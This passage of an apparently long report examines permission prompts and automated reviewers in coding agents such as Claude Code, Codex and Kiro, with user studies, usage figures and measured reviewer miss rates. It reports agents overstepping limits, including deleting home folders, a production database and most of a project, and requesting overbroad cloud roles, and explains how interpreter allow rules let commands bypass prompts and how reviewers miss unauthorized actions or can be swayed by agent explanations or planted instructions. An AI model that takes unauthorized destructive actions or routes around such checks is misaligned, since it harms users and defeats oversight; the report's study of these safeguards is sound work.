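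The lack of stakes can't explain the whole gap, because Yan's participants also had nothing to lose and still stopped most of the overreach. They received $10 for a simulation that didn't involve their own money or accounts.

#### The information in the prompt

Hossain and colleagues provide the best evidence about wording because they changed how requests were displayed but kept the requests the same. In one scenario, the user lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file and then ask to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can't tell from the request that anything is wrong.

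Participants caught 45.0% of the unsafe requests when they saw a short description of the action. They caught 56.7% when they also saw the exact details of the action, and 67.5% when the display added the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. They caught 75.8% with a fourth version, which organized the same facts around the combined consequence, such as an attachment containing data from raw invoice rows. The last improvement could be due to chance, but the overall gain from more information was large.

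This could partly explain why people outside the software industry did better in Yan's study than paid testers did in Anthropic's. Yan's prompts described the consequence in ordinary words, such as "Permanently delete an old work timesheet", whereas Anthropic's testers had to recognize a dangerous command.

More informative prompts take longer to read. The median decision in Hossain and colleagues' study took 16.3 seconds with the short prompt and 33.2 seconds with the summary of consequences, and the share of harmless requests that participants approved fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, as before, the fuller version would add about 4.7 hours of reading per thousand prompts and raise the chance of catching the one danger by 31 percentage points, or about 15 hours for each additional danger caught. That time would be well spent if it saved a company's production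 database, but not if the worst outcome were a lost scratch folder. Skipping some prompts can be reasonable if the user has a good idea of what could go wrong.

#### Visible and hidden dangers

People catch more problems when there are visible signs of them. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants readily identified faulty code when the checks failed, while the share who fixed a hidden defect ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. The kind of danger that researchers plant can therefore affect the catch rate as much as anything about the participants, and the rate for one kind is weak evidence of the rate for another.

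#### Skill and experience

In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners fixed 16.7% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. These figures are rough because the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Li and colleagues found technical experts more susceptible in some scenarios, apparently because they trusted the agent's process and paid too little attention to its content. Programming skill helps people recognize faults, but it doesn't ensure that they check for them.

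#### Feedback

After the first round, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had turned out. In the second round, participants fixed 51.4% of hidden defects, up from 27.8%, although practice may also have helped. Seeing a failure may not keep users careful for long, though the samples are small. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

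Users of coding agents seldom get such feedback, because a harmful command may leave no visible trace. They can't rely on their own confidence either. In 79% of the cases where participants failed to fix a hidden defect, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5.

#### The number of prompts

Repetition is a plausible cause of missed dangerous requests, but these studies suggest it is not the main one. In Anthropic's study, the catch rate fell by about 12 percentage points between early and late prompts. In Hossain and colleagues' study, which asked each person only twelve questions, changing the display made a difference of 31 points. Cutting the number of prompts may help, but people can still miss an early dangerous request if they can't tell what it does or aren't expecting it.

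### An experiment in real projects

A decisive study would take place in people's own projects, where a mistake would matter to them. Users and their employers would agree in advance to occasional planted requests over several months, without knowing when they would come. Each would appear at a believable point in a real task. If the user approved it, nothing would run, and the software would immediately reveal the test and ask whether the user had noticed the danger. The answer would separate people who hadn't read the request from those who had read it and thought it was safe.

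An experiment would have to vary several things at random. Some users would answer many harmless prompts before the planted dangerous one, while others would answer few because the software let routine actions run inside a sandbox. Some would see a raw command and others a description of its effects. The dangerous requests would range from obvious deletions to actions whose harm is clear only from earlier steps. The experiment would test two hypotheses that Wu and colleagues leave for future research: that people review requests less closely as the number in a session grows, and that they decide better when a prompt previews an action's effects.

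Each person's first planted request would be the most informative, because people who have just failed a test will probably watch for the next one. A study using only one request per person would need many participants. About 100 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5%, but detecting a fall from 17% to 13% would take about 1,250 in each group. A tool vendor could recruit that many people far more easily than a university. To avoid the doubts about Anthropic's study, outside researchers would need to choose the requests and publish the results whatever they were.

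The study would also need to record how long people take to decide and how many harmless requests they reject, because a user who refused everything would catch every dangerous request but make the agent useless. It would have to follow what happens after an approval, since a developer watching the agent might stop a harmful action seconds later.

Finally, it would have to count people who have turned prompts off. They can't refuse a planted request, so a catch rate based only on people who still answer prompts would overstate how much human review protects users as a whole.

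## How users turn the prompts off

Claude Code users can stop permission prompts by answering "don't ask again", writing allow rules, or using bypass mode. Most have done at least one of these. Each choice also covers commands the agent hasn't written yet, whereas approving a dangerous command by mistake affects only one action.

### From one command to every command

When a user answers "don't ask again" to a prompt for `npm test`, Claude Code saves a rule for `npm test *`. The asterisk stands for any text, so the rule also covers `npm test` with other options after it. When the agent chains several commands together, one answer saves a separate rule for each command that needed approval, up to five, according to Anthropic.

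These rules last until someone removes them, but if the user gives a similar answer to a file edit prompt, the permission ends with the session. This seems backwards, since file edits are usually easier to undo than commands.

Users can also write allow rules in a settings file, where a small change in wording can permit far more commands. Bash is the tool that runs the agent's commands, and the rule `Bash(git log *)` lets the agent read the project's history, while `Bash(git *)` allows every git command, including those that discard work or send it to a shared repository. Developers can put such rules in a file that everyone on the project shares, so one person's choice can remove prompts for colleagues.

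A user turns on bypass mode by starting Claude Code with `--dangerously-skip-permissions` or by making the mode the default in their own settings. The first time, Claude Code shows a warning and asks them to accept responsibility for whatever the agent does without permission checks. If they decline, Claude Code exits. If they accept, it records the answer and skips the warning in later sessions. If bypass mode is the default, those sessions also start without permission prompts.

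Claude Code still shows a prompt when it recognizes an attempt to delete the home folder. In a terminal, it refuses the command if the user doesn't respond within two minutes. Users can now turn off even this prompt with the `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS` setting, which Anthropic recommends only in an isolated environment whose contents they can do without.

Bypass mode also weakens plan mode. In a terminal session where bypass is available, Claude Code still instructs the model to plan without editing, but it no longer blocks the edits and commands the model attempts while planning. A user who chose plan mode to review a proposal first then relies on the model to follow that instruction.

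### Why a rule for Python covers almost everything

Python is a programming language, and the `python` command starts its interpreter, the program that runs Python code. The allow rule `Bash(python:*)` lets the agent run any command that consists of `python` followed by anything at all. (Claude Code treats `:*` at the end of a rule the same as a space and an asterisk.) A user might add it after approving many harmless test scripts. Suppose the agent later decides to delete a folder:

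1. The usual command for deleting things is `rm`, which the user hasn't allowed. If the agent used it, a prompt would appear.
2. Python code can also delete folders. The agent writes a few lines of it and includes them in a command that begins with `python`.
3. Claude Code compares the command with the user's rules, finds a match, and runs it without asking.
4. The code deletes the folder, using the same access to the computer that the user has.

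The same rule would let the agent upload a file, change a database or start another program. The agent may do this without trying to evade the prompts, since a short script is a normal way to do a fiddly job. A deny rule for `rm` wouldn't help, because the Python code can delete the folder without running `rm`. Zhong and colleagues give this substitution as an example of how agents get past command filters.

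A rule that allows only one named script is much narrower, as long as the agent can't rewrite the script. Node, which runs JavaScript, can do the same things as Python, and so can tools that launch other commands. Anthropic warns that a rule for `devbox run *`, which runs commands inside a prepared development environment, would also allow a command that deletes the current folder.

Anthropic treats rules that approve every use of an interpreter as permission to run arbitrary code, and suggests that many users add them for convenience. Claude Code's auto mode ignores these rules because they would let the riskiest commands skip its automated reviewer. They take effect again when the user leaves auto mode.

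### How many users have loosened the prompts

Anthropic published figures on all three routes as of June 2026, and Giri and Raina published one for Kiro in November.

| Product | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Active command-line users who had written an allow rule for shell commands | 49.5% |
| Claude Code | Users who had used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% |
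| Claude Code | Interactive sessions that began in bypass mode | 25% |
| Kiro | Interactive command-line sessions that began with `trust-all-tools` | 13.4% |

The 62% figure is the hardest to interpret because it groups someone who once stopped the prompts for `npm test` with someone who never sees a prompt. The 25% figure better indicates how often the prompts are off altogether, but it counts sessions rather than people, so a fairly small number of heavy users could account for much of it. It also doesn't distinguish sessions on a developer's own laptop from those on an isolated machine, where Anthropic considers bypass mode acceptable.

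Kiro users could also avoid prompts by approving tools in advance in a custom agent. The 13.4% doesn't include this, so Kiro's lower figure doesn't show that its users were more patient.

The share of Claude Code users with a handwritten allow rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Part of that growth would happen even if nobody's habits were changing, because anyone who has written a rule stays in the count and the share tends to rise as people have more time to write their first one. The share also couldn't have kept growing at that rate, since it would have reached 100% within about a year.

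Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command outright and another 43% have interpreter rules such as `Bash(python:*)`. These could be shares of all active users, which seems the more natural reading, or only of users who wrote rules. Nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that permits almost anything in the first case, and about half did in the second.

The only outside check comes from the security company UpGuard (2026), which collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on the code-sharing site GitHub. Of these, 14.5% allowed any Python command, 14.4% allowed any Node command, and 2.6% let the agent start a shell that could run anything. Fewer than a third of the files contained any of these rules, even assuming that no file contained more than one.

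That is well below what Anthropic's numbers seem to suggest, but Anthropic counted users, while UpGuard counted files, which usually belong to a single project. If a developer had a broad rule in one project and cautious settings in four others, Anthropic would count one risky user, while UpGuard would count one risky file out of five. UpGuard also published its analysis in January, five months before Anthropic's figures. Its sample is unusual too, because developers normally don't publish this file. Those who did may be less careful than average, in which case the true shares would be even lower.

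UpGuard also found that 22.2% of files allowed any use of `rm` and 19.7% allowed the agent to push code to a shared repository. Only 1.1% contained a deny rule. UpGuard counted rules for the search tool `find`, which appeared in 29.0% of files, as dangerous because `find` can run other programs. In current versions of Claude Code, however, a general rule for `find` no longer covers searches that delete files or run programs.

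UpGuard concluded that many developers put convenience ahead of security, but the software also influenced their choices. UpGuard says Claude Code offered to save a rule after repeated approvals, and that the proposed rule could be broad enough to allow any Python script to run. A user who accepted may have wanted a much narrower rule. Anthropic says Claude Code now offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything that answer would allow.

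### The February 2026 autonomy study

The best evidence on how habits change with experience comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyzed real Claude Code use from late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approval, which the paper calls full auto-approve, in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

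More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. The study defines a turn as the period from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases. Anthropic took this as a sign that better models weren't the only cause, and suggested that experienced users were also coming to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious tasks. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic's possible explanations are that the user base doubled by mid-February and that people went back from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

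Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled among Anthropic staff, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic also looked at other companies' agents that use its models, and people appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Claude classified these calls and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when there was none, so the true figures are probably lower.

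Anthropic concluded that experienced users still oversaw the agent, but had moved from approving each action to letting it work and stepping in when something went wrong. It acknowledged that Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the change could be people adjusting the product to suit preferences they already had.

The study also covered only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study was published in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been inclined to turn prompts off from the start. Because the curve compares people at different levels of experience, and only those who kept going reach the far end, it doesn't show how much any one person changed.

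The rise in interruptions is also weaker evidence of vigilance than it looks. Users who see a permission prompt can redirect the agent by rejecting it, but users who have turned the prompts off have to interrupt, so some of the increase may be the same corrections made in a different way. Longer turns also give people more chances to interrupt. If experienced users' turns contained twice as much work as beginners' turns, interrupting 9% of them would mean slightly fewer interruptions per unit of work than beginners make. Anthropic also reports interruptions by experience rather than by permission setting, so the people who interrupted most could have been those who still had prompts on.

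Users interrupted mostly for reasons related to finishing the task. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). The next was that Claude was slow, hanging or excessive (17%). The other three reasons listed were that users had enough help to continue alone, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their requirements. Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the five, although some corrections could have had that effect. Someone watching for mistakes may also notice a dangerous command, but the study doesn't measure how often.

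Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* is less reassuring about long runs. The analytics vendor found that the top 0.1% of agents ran for more than an hour and that over 80% of long turns had little supervision. It credits newer models for the longer runs, which suggests that model capability mattered more than the smooth curve in Anthropic's data implies.

### Fatigue or earned trust

Someone suffering from approval fatigue turns the prompts off because they have become noise. Someone who has come to trust the agent turns them off because its record makes most checks seem unnecessary. Both would show up in Anthropic's data as more auto-approval with experience, but they make different predictions about other behavior:

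| | If the cause is fatigue | If the cause is earned trust |
|---|---|---|
| When users turn prompts off | After many prompts, even if the agent has made mistakes | After a run of good work, even if there were few prompts |
| What they allow | Whatever stops the interruptions | The kinds of work the agent has done well |
| After a serious mistake | They leave the prompts off | They turn at least some back on |
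| With an unfamiliar agent | They turn prompts off quickly | They start again with prompts on |

The breadth of the rules suggests fatigue somewhat more than trust. A user who had learned to trust the agent with a project's tests could allow only those tests, and might use deny rules for anything more dangerous. Allowing all of Python, with almost no deny rules, looks more like an attempt to stop the prompts. But broad rules are also easier to write, and some users may not realize how much they cover.

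User complaints also suggest that people were tired of the prompts. One user wrote to Kiro's developers, "I am really tired of approving every single request." According to Anthropic, fatigue was pushing engineers at the software company Gusto toward skipping permission checks entirely. Both accounts come from vendors promoting automated reviewers, and being tired of prompts isn't in itself approval fatigue.

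The rise in interruptions, however, is evidence of trust, though only modest evidence for the reasons above. People who had stopped caring what the agent did would have little reason to step in. Practitioners' own accounts support both explanations, since about as many said they had become less careful about requests as said they watched a reliable agent less closely.

Many users may have turned the prompts off simply because they didn't want to wait. Another Kiro user complained that constant approvals kill momentum during long tasks, and a developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. If waiting is the main problem, people should be willing to accept the same amount of review at the end of a task instead of in the middle.

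Even users who are neither tired of prompts nor trusting of the agent may turn off a protection that blocks their task. Zhong and colleagues describe a Cursor user who turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Vendors could use their existing records to check whether people who undo an agent's work after a serious mistake go back to approving actions. They could also compare users who have had similar success with the agent but seen different numbers of prompts. If those who saw more prompts were much more likely to switch to bypass mode, trust couldn't be the whole explanation.

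### Whether repeated approval shows a lasting preference

The reason a user approved an action matters when software uses past approvals to predict what the user will want. Salerno and colleagues warn against this because some of those approvals come from habit or haste.

Some approvals do reveal a stable preference. A developer who has allowed `npm test` forty times almost certainly wants the tests to run, and another prompt would waste time. UpGuard, which is otherwise critical of broad permissions, calls it sensible for the software to learn from repeated approvals of an action. Extending those approvals to other actions is much harder to justify. Someone who has approved forty Python test runs hasn't considered whether Python should be able to delete a folder, so those approvals aren't evidence that they would allow it.

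A tired user who turns off prompts wants fewer interruptions, and it would be patronizing to treat that wish as a mistake. But the user may not have judged whether the newly permitted actions are safe. A vendor can reduce interruptions without assuming the user has made that judgment, for example by running routine commands in a sandbox instead of allowing all of them everywhere.

Deliberate choices deserve more weight than repeated clicks. It is hard to accidentally start a session with a flag that contains the word "dangerously". But someone who deliberately turns on bypass mode to meet a deadline this evening may not want it next week in a different project, where a saved default will still apply. A person's general view can also conflict with a decision they make during a task, as it did for some of Yan's participants, and it isn't obvious which better represents what the person wants.

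One partial remedy would be to let broad rules expire. Renewing a rule a few weeks later, between tasks, would be better evidence of a lasting preference than the original click. But the renewal would itself be a prompt, and if it appeared too often, people would learn to approve it without reading it.

### Damage with the prompts off

Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files, which give some idea of the possible harm. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 products. The researchers excluded cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They classified 158 reports as confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrations of how an attack could work, and 83 as weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause damage.

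In 80 of the 290 reports (28%), one cause was that the user had let actions run without prompts. In 31, a prompt had appeared but lacked the information the user needed to decide. Six reports involved both problems, so 105 involved at least one. Reports could have several causes, and the researchers more often blamed mistakes by the model (168 reports) or failings in the surrounding software (218).

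The 28% figure doesn't show that turning off prompts makes damage more likely. If about a quarter of all sessions ran without prompts, as in Claude Code in June 2026, about a quarter of the damage would happen in those sessions even if prompts made no difference. That comparison is rough, because the reports cover other products and earlier years. People also choose which incidents to make public, and users who turn prompts off may give their agents longer or riskier tasks. The study shows that damage happens in sessions without prompts, but not how much of it the prompts would have prevented.

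Of the incidents and attack demonstrations where the researchers could tell whether the user could recover, 40% involved permanent loss. Of all reports where the scope of the harm was known, 42% involved harm outside the project folder, which the project's version history can't undo.

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated several cases in which its GPT-5.6 model unexpectedly deleted users' files. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said this happened most often when people ran Codex with full access and without a sandbox or automated review. The model tried to set up a temporary folder by changing the setting that programs use to find the user's home folder. It then deleted the real home folder, which Sottiaux called "an honest mistake".

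A prompt might have stopped some of these deletions, but a user could easily have mistaken the command for routine cleanup. Codex's default sandbox would have been more reliable, because it prevents commands from changing files outside the project and temporary folders.

Much the same accident has happened with prompts on. Docker, which makes software that developers use to isolate programs, describes a case from October 2025 in which Claude Code deleted all of a user's own files. The user, Wolak, wasn't in bypass mode and had approved the command. Neither Wolak nor Claude Code's permission system had detected that the computer would expand it into a far more destructive command than it appeared to be.

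The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud when the agent destroyed the live system behind an online course platform, including a database with years of course data. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, which Grigorev wrote as alexeyondata, traces the loss to a command for Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud systems, and explains how he recovered the database. Fortune (2026) reports that, because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the software could not correctly distinguish real systems from duplicates it could safely delete. Even a user who read the Terraform command carefully could have approved it without knowing that the laptop was set up wrongly.

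## Automated reviewers that replace the prompt

Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon have automated reviewers that approve or block actions in the user's place. These reviewers don't run short of time, but they can misjudge an action, and they usually have less information than the user about what the user wants. The three products differ in which actions they review and when a person has to decide instead.

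### How auto mode handles an action

In Claude Code's auto mode, an action goes through up to five steps, as Anthropic describes them:

1. Claude Code checks the user's own rules, which usually settle any action they match.
2. If no rule applies, reading files and editing files in the project folder need no review. There are exceptions for sensitive files, such as those that hold Claude Code's own settings.
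3. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands and network requests, goes to a fast filter. This is a model that answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter objects, a slower check looks at the same information again and reasons through it before deciding.
5. If the slower check also objects, the action doesn't run. The agent gets a reason, usually the name of the rule it broke, and has to look for a safer way to continue.

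Auto mode pauses and permission prompts return after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Any allowed action resets the consecutive count. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt.

If the agent is running unattended, nobody is there to step in when it reaches this limit. In March 2026, Claude Code ended an unattended run at that point. The current version still refuses the blocked action but lets the agent keep working. The agent can therefore keep trying forbidden actions, although the reviewer checks each attempt.

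Anthropic leaves project edits unreviewed because users can inspect and undo them through version control, and because reviewing each one would slow routine coding. For other actions, the reviewer started with more than twenty default rules. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, relying on untrusted code or services, and skipping review or interfering with other people's work. Exceptions allow routine steps, such as installing packages the project already lists.

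The list has since grown to include Terraform commands that destroy cloud systems, like the one that deleted Grigorev's database. Users can lift many blocks by explicitly approving the action, but since the summer the reviewer has been designed never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination. To do that, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

### What the reviewer reads

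The reviewer reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's instruction file. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls from the reviewer's input.

Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. An agent about to delete files might write that the user had implicitly approved it earlier, or that the files were certainly its own, and a reviewer that read this could accept it. Without the explanation, the reviewer has to compare the action with what the user asked for.

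The tool results are left out for a different reason. They include web pages and files, where attackers can plant instructions, and a reviewer that never reads the results can't follow those instructions. The agent still reads them, but a separate program scans them first and adds a warning if something looks like an attack.

An automated reviewer can often judge an action from the user's request and the command alone. In one case inside Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account. The reviewer could detect the mismatch without access to Claude's reasons for choosing that role.

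Anthropic also tested giving the reviewer different information. The reviewer did worse on overreach when it received the agent's messages and the tool results. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked things users had plainly asked for.

Without tool results, the reviewer can lack facts it needs to judge an action. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that job in a list of the user's jobs or made the name up. Anthropic has since filled some of these gaps by having Claude Code collect facts itself. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and reports the result to the reviewer.

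### "Clean up old branches"

A branch is a separate line of work in a git project, stored on the user's computer, on a server shared with colleagues, or both. In a case Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches". Claude listed the branches on the server, worked out a name pattern, and issued a command to delete every branch that matched it.

Listing the branches changes nothing, so it needs no review. The deletion goes to the reviewer, which has to separate the user's request from the choices Claude made in carrying it out:

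| What the user asked for | What the agent inferred |
|---|---|
| Clean up | Delete permanently |
| Branches | Branches on the shared server, as well as or instead of the user's own copies |
| Old ones | Everything that matches a name pattern |

Each inference could be right, but under the reviewer's instructions, anything the agent chose for itself is unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Being related to the request doesn't authorize the deletion. The reviewer should block it because the request was vague and the deletion would be hard to reverse.

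Claude could then show the user the list and ask for approval. A general "yes, you can delete branches" might not clear the block, because an approval has to name the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. In Anthropic's example, "you can force-push" doesn't clear a block unless the user names the branch. (A force push overwrites a branch's history on the server.) The approval normally covers only that one action.

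Users can also state limits in the conversation. If someone writes "don't push", the reviewer should block pushes until that person lifts the restriction. But the restriction can disappear if Claude Code condenses a long conversation and drops the message, so a deny rule is safer.

The reviewer sometimes approves actions that Anthropic wants it to block. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For example, when a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (pull request), the reviewer treated this as permission for a force push. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects.

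### How often auto mode is wrong

A false positive is a harmless action that the reviewer blocks, and a false negative is a dangerous action that it allows. The false negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer allows, so a reviewer with a 17% miss rate has an 83% catch rate.

Anthropic's March tests show how each stage affects these errors:

| | Ordinary tool calls blocked (10,000 calls) | Real overreach missed (52 cases) | Synthetic data leaks missed (1,000 cases) |
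|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The filter alone would have blocked about 850 of the 10,000 ordinary calls. The slower check released roughly 810 of those, but it also released some dangerous actions that the filter had caught, which more than doubled the miss rate for real overreach. Anthropic chose to use both checks, which together are less strict than the filter alone but interrupt ordinary work less.

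The 17% figure is rough because it rests on about nine misses in 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The sample therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which the reviewer might also miss more often.

A false positive usually does little harm, because the agent gets another try and the user may never need to step in. But false positives make it hard to judge the reviewer by how often it blocks. Anthropic reports that about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May included a block, and takes this as evidence that the reviewer is useful. With a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 tool calls would have about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block even if the agent never did anything dangerous.

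In August, Anthropic reported miss rates of 11% and 7% from two other tests. These tests and the March one, which had a 17% miss rate, each used a different set of actions, so the lower rates don't necessarily mean steady progress. The 11% is for the clearly dangerous commands that Anthropic chose to show the 1,053 paid testers. The March cases often depended on whether the user had consented, which is probably harder to judge.

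Comparing auto mode with those testers is fairer, since both reviewed the same commands. Auto mode blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while the testers refused only 6 that auto mode would have allowed. Using the testers as a second check on whatever auto mode approved would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, though testers who knew that a reviewer had already passed a command might have been even less careful.

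The 7% figure comes from Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety. In a two-week pilot, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the successful ones. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo's separate set of attacks, which Anthropic never saw, included some that the old version had missed, and the new version caught about half of these. It also missed about 2% of the attacks that the old version had caught.

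Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on the unseen attacks suggests that Anthropic did more than fix the examples it had been given. Anthropic cautions against reading 7% as the miss rate in real use, because the attacks were designed to find weaknesses. Anthropic doesn't say whether the stronger reviewer also blocks more harmless actions.

Anthropic also commissioned an outside evaluator, Trajectory Labs, to test resistance to prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review.

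This result is impressive for Claude Code as a whole, but it shows very little about the reviewer. In bypass mode, which has no reviewer, the attacks succeeded against the Claude models only 0.09% of the time, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Auto-review had many more attacks to stop, because 19.03% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol without it. It was associated with a drop of about 70% in that rate.

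The 720 attempts also provide less evidence than 720 independent attempts would, because ten runs of the same scenario are likely to end the same way. If each scenario counts once, zero successes in 72 is compatible with a true success rate of about 4%. The test used Trajectory Labs' own browser connection rather than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

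### Auto-review and Approve for me

Codex's Auto-review changes only what happens at the sandbox boundary. It sends the agent's requests to cross that boundary to a separate reviewer instead of the user.

Trębacz and colleagues explain that OpenAI uses a separate model because the main agent is under pressure to finish the task and may treat the need for approval as another obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run.

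OpenAI's reviewer also receives more information than Anthropic's. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it reads the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, and it can run its own read-only checks. This should help it identify whose files a command would delete, but also exposes it to the persuasive explanations and planted instructions that Anthropic withholds from its reviewer. Neither reviewer receives the agent's hidden reasoning.

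Approve for me, a feature in Amazon's Kiro, reviews any action that the user's rules don't cover. It approves the action, blocks it, or prompts the user in uncertain cases. The feature is off by default.

| | Auto mode (Claude Code) | Auto-review (Codex) | Approve for me (Kiro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets a review | Most commands and network requests, but few project edits | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary | Actions that no rule covers |
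| What the reviewer can decide | Allow or block | Allow or block | Allow, block or ask the user |
| After repeated blocks | Prompts return after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The agent's turn ends after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews | Prompts return after 3 steps in a row with a block |

OpenAI and Amazon have published figures from their own staff's use. In OpenAI's illustration of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after 4 denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3.

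Giri and Raina report that permission rules settled about 70% of actions in Kiro and the reviewer handled the other 30%. Of those, the reviewer settled roughly 97% without asking the user, referred about 2% to the user and blocked under 1%. For 10,000 actions, that would mean about 3,000 reviews and 60 questions to the user, twenty times as many as in OpenAI's example. The two companies' staff were doing different work under different rules, so the difference doesn't show that Kiro's reviewer is more cautious.

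Sixty questions are still far fewer than the roughly 1,580 prompts that Kiro's earlier rate of 15.8% would produce. With fewer questions, the user might read each one more carefully, although Yan's participants did no better when a model sent them only the doubtful actions.

None of these figures shows how many dangerous actions got through. Giri and Raina don't give a miss rate. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic overreach. It also caught 99.3% of prompt injection cases that involved running outside code, stealing secrets or uploading data, but this fell to 90.2% when the cases also included destructive deletions and data tampering. They say most of the additional misses weren't serious, and that researchers often agreed with Auto-review. The companies' own numbers can't show whether Auto-review misses more than auto mode, because each company wrote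 its own test cases.

### When users leave limits unstated

Two independent studies tested the reviewers on a harder problem, in which the user's aim is clear but the limits aren't. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for an agent to tidy up simulated computer systems by deleting branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services or deleting stored files.

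The requests vary in three respects:

- How direct the instruction is. One version tells the agent to cancel a job, while another only hints that the job "could use attention".
- How much the description could cover. It may name a single job, or refer to a whole range of tickets whose jobs don't all belong to the user.
- How serious a mistake would be. The job may be in a test area or on a system that other people depend on.

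An answer key lists what the agent may change for each request, and changing anything else counts as unsafe. Ji and colleagues ran the tasks on an April version of auto mode and examined 253 actions that changed something, of which 142 were unsafe. Auto mode let 115 of the unsafe actions run, a miss rate of 81.0%.

Fifty-one of the misses were edits to project files, which auto mode doesn't review. The simulated systems kept their records in those files, so an edit could have the same effect as deleting a stored object. The agent often edited the files because it couldn't find the command it expected, and it wasn't trying to avoid review. In many real systems, changing a local file wouldn't delete anything elsewhere, so the simulation may exaggerate this problem. The problem matters more for teams that control their systems through files in the project.

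Excluding the edits, which the reviewer did not judge, leaves 160 actions. The reviewer blocked 27 of the 91 unsafe ones (29.7%) and missed the other 64 (70.3%). It also blocked 22 of the 69 harmless ones (31.9%), so on these tasks a block was no evidence that an action was unsafe.

The way users phrased their instructions made no clear difference, but the stakes did. On the more important systems, the miss rate for all actions fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while the share of harmless actions blocked rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. The reviewer also seemed more likely to block commands that affected many things at once, though differences between the tasks explain part of that. Ji and colleagues suspect that it reacts to how sweeping an action looks instead of checking whether the user authorized each target.

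They warn against comparing their results with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Real requests are probably easier on average. Still, the tasks resemble incidents that Anthropic says auto mode is meant to stop, including the vague request to clean up branches. In auto mode, the agent safely completed about 42 of the 128 tasks, only slightly more than the 38 in bypass mode.

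#### Rules that nobody stated

In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on Alibaba's agent, Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of the unauthorized actions and blocked 37% of the authorized ones. The figures were 93% and 10% for Codex, and 80% and 31% for Qwen Code. The researchers could not show that any of the three reviewers told the two kinds of action apart.

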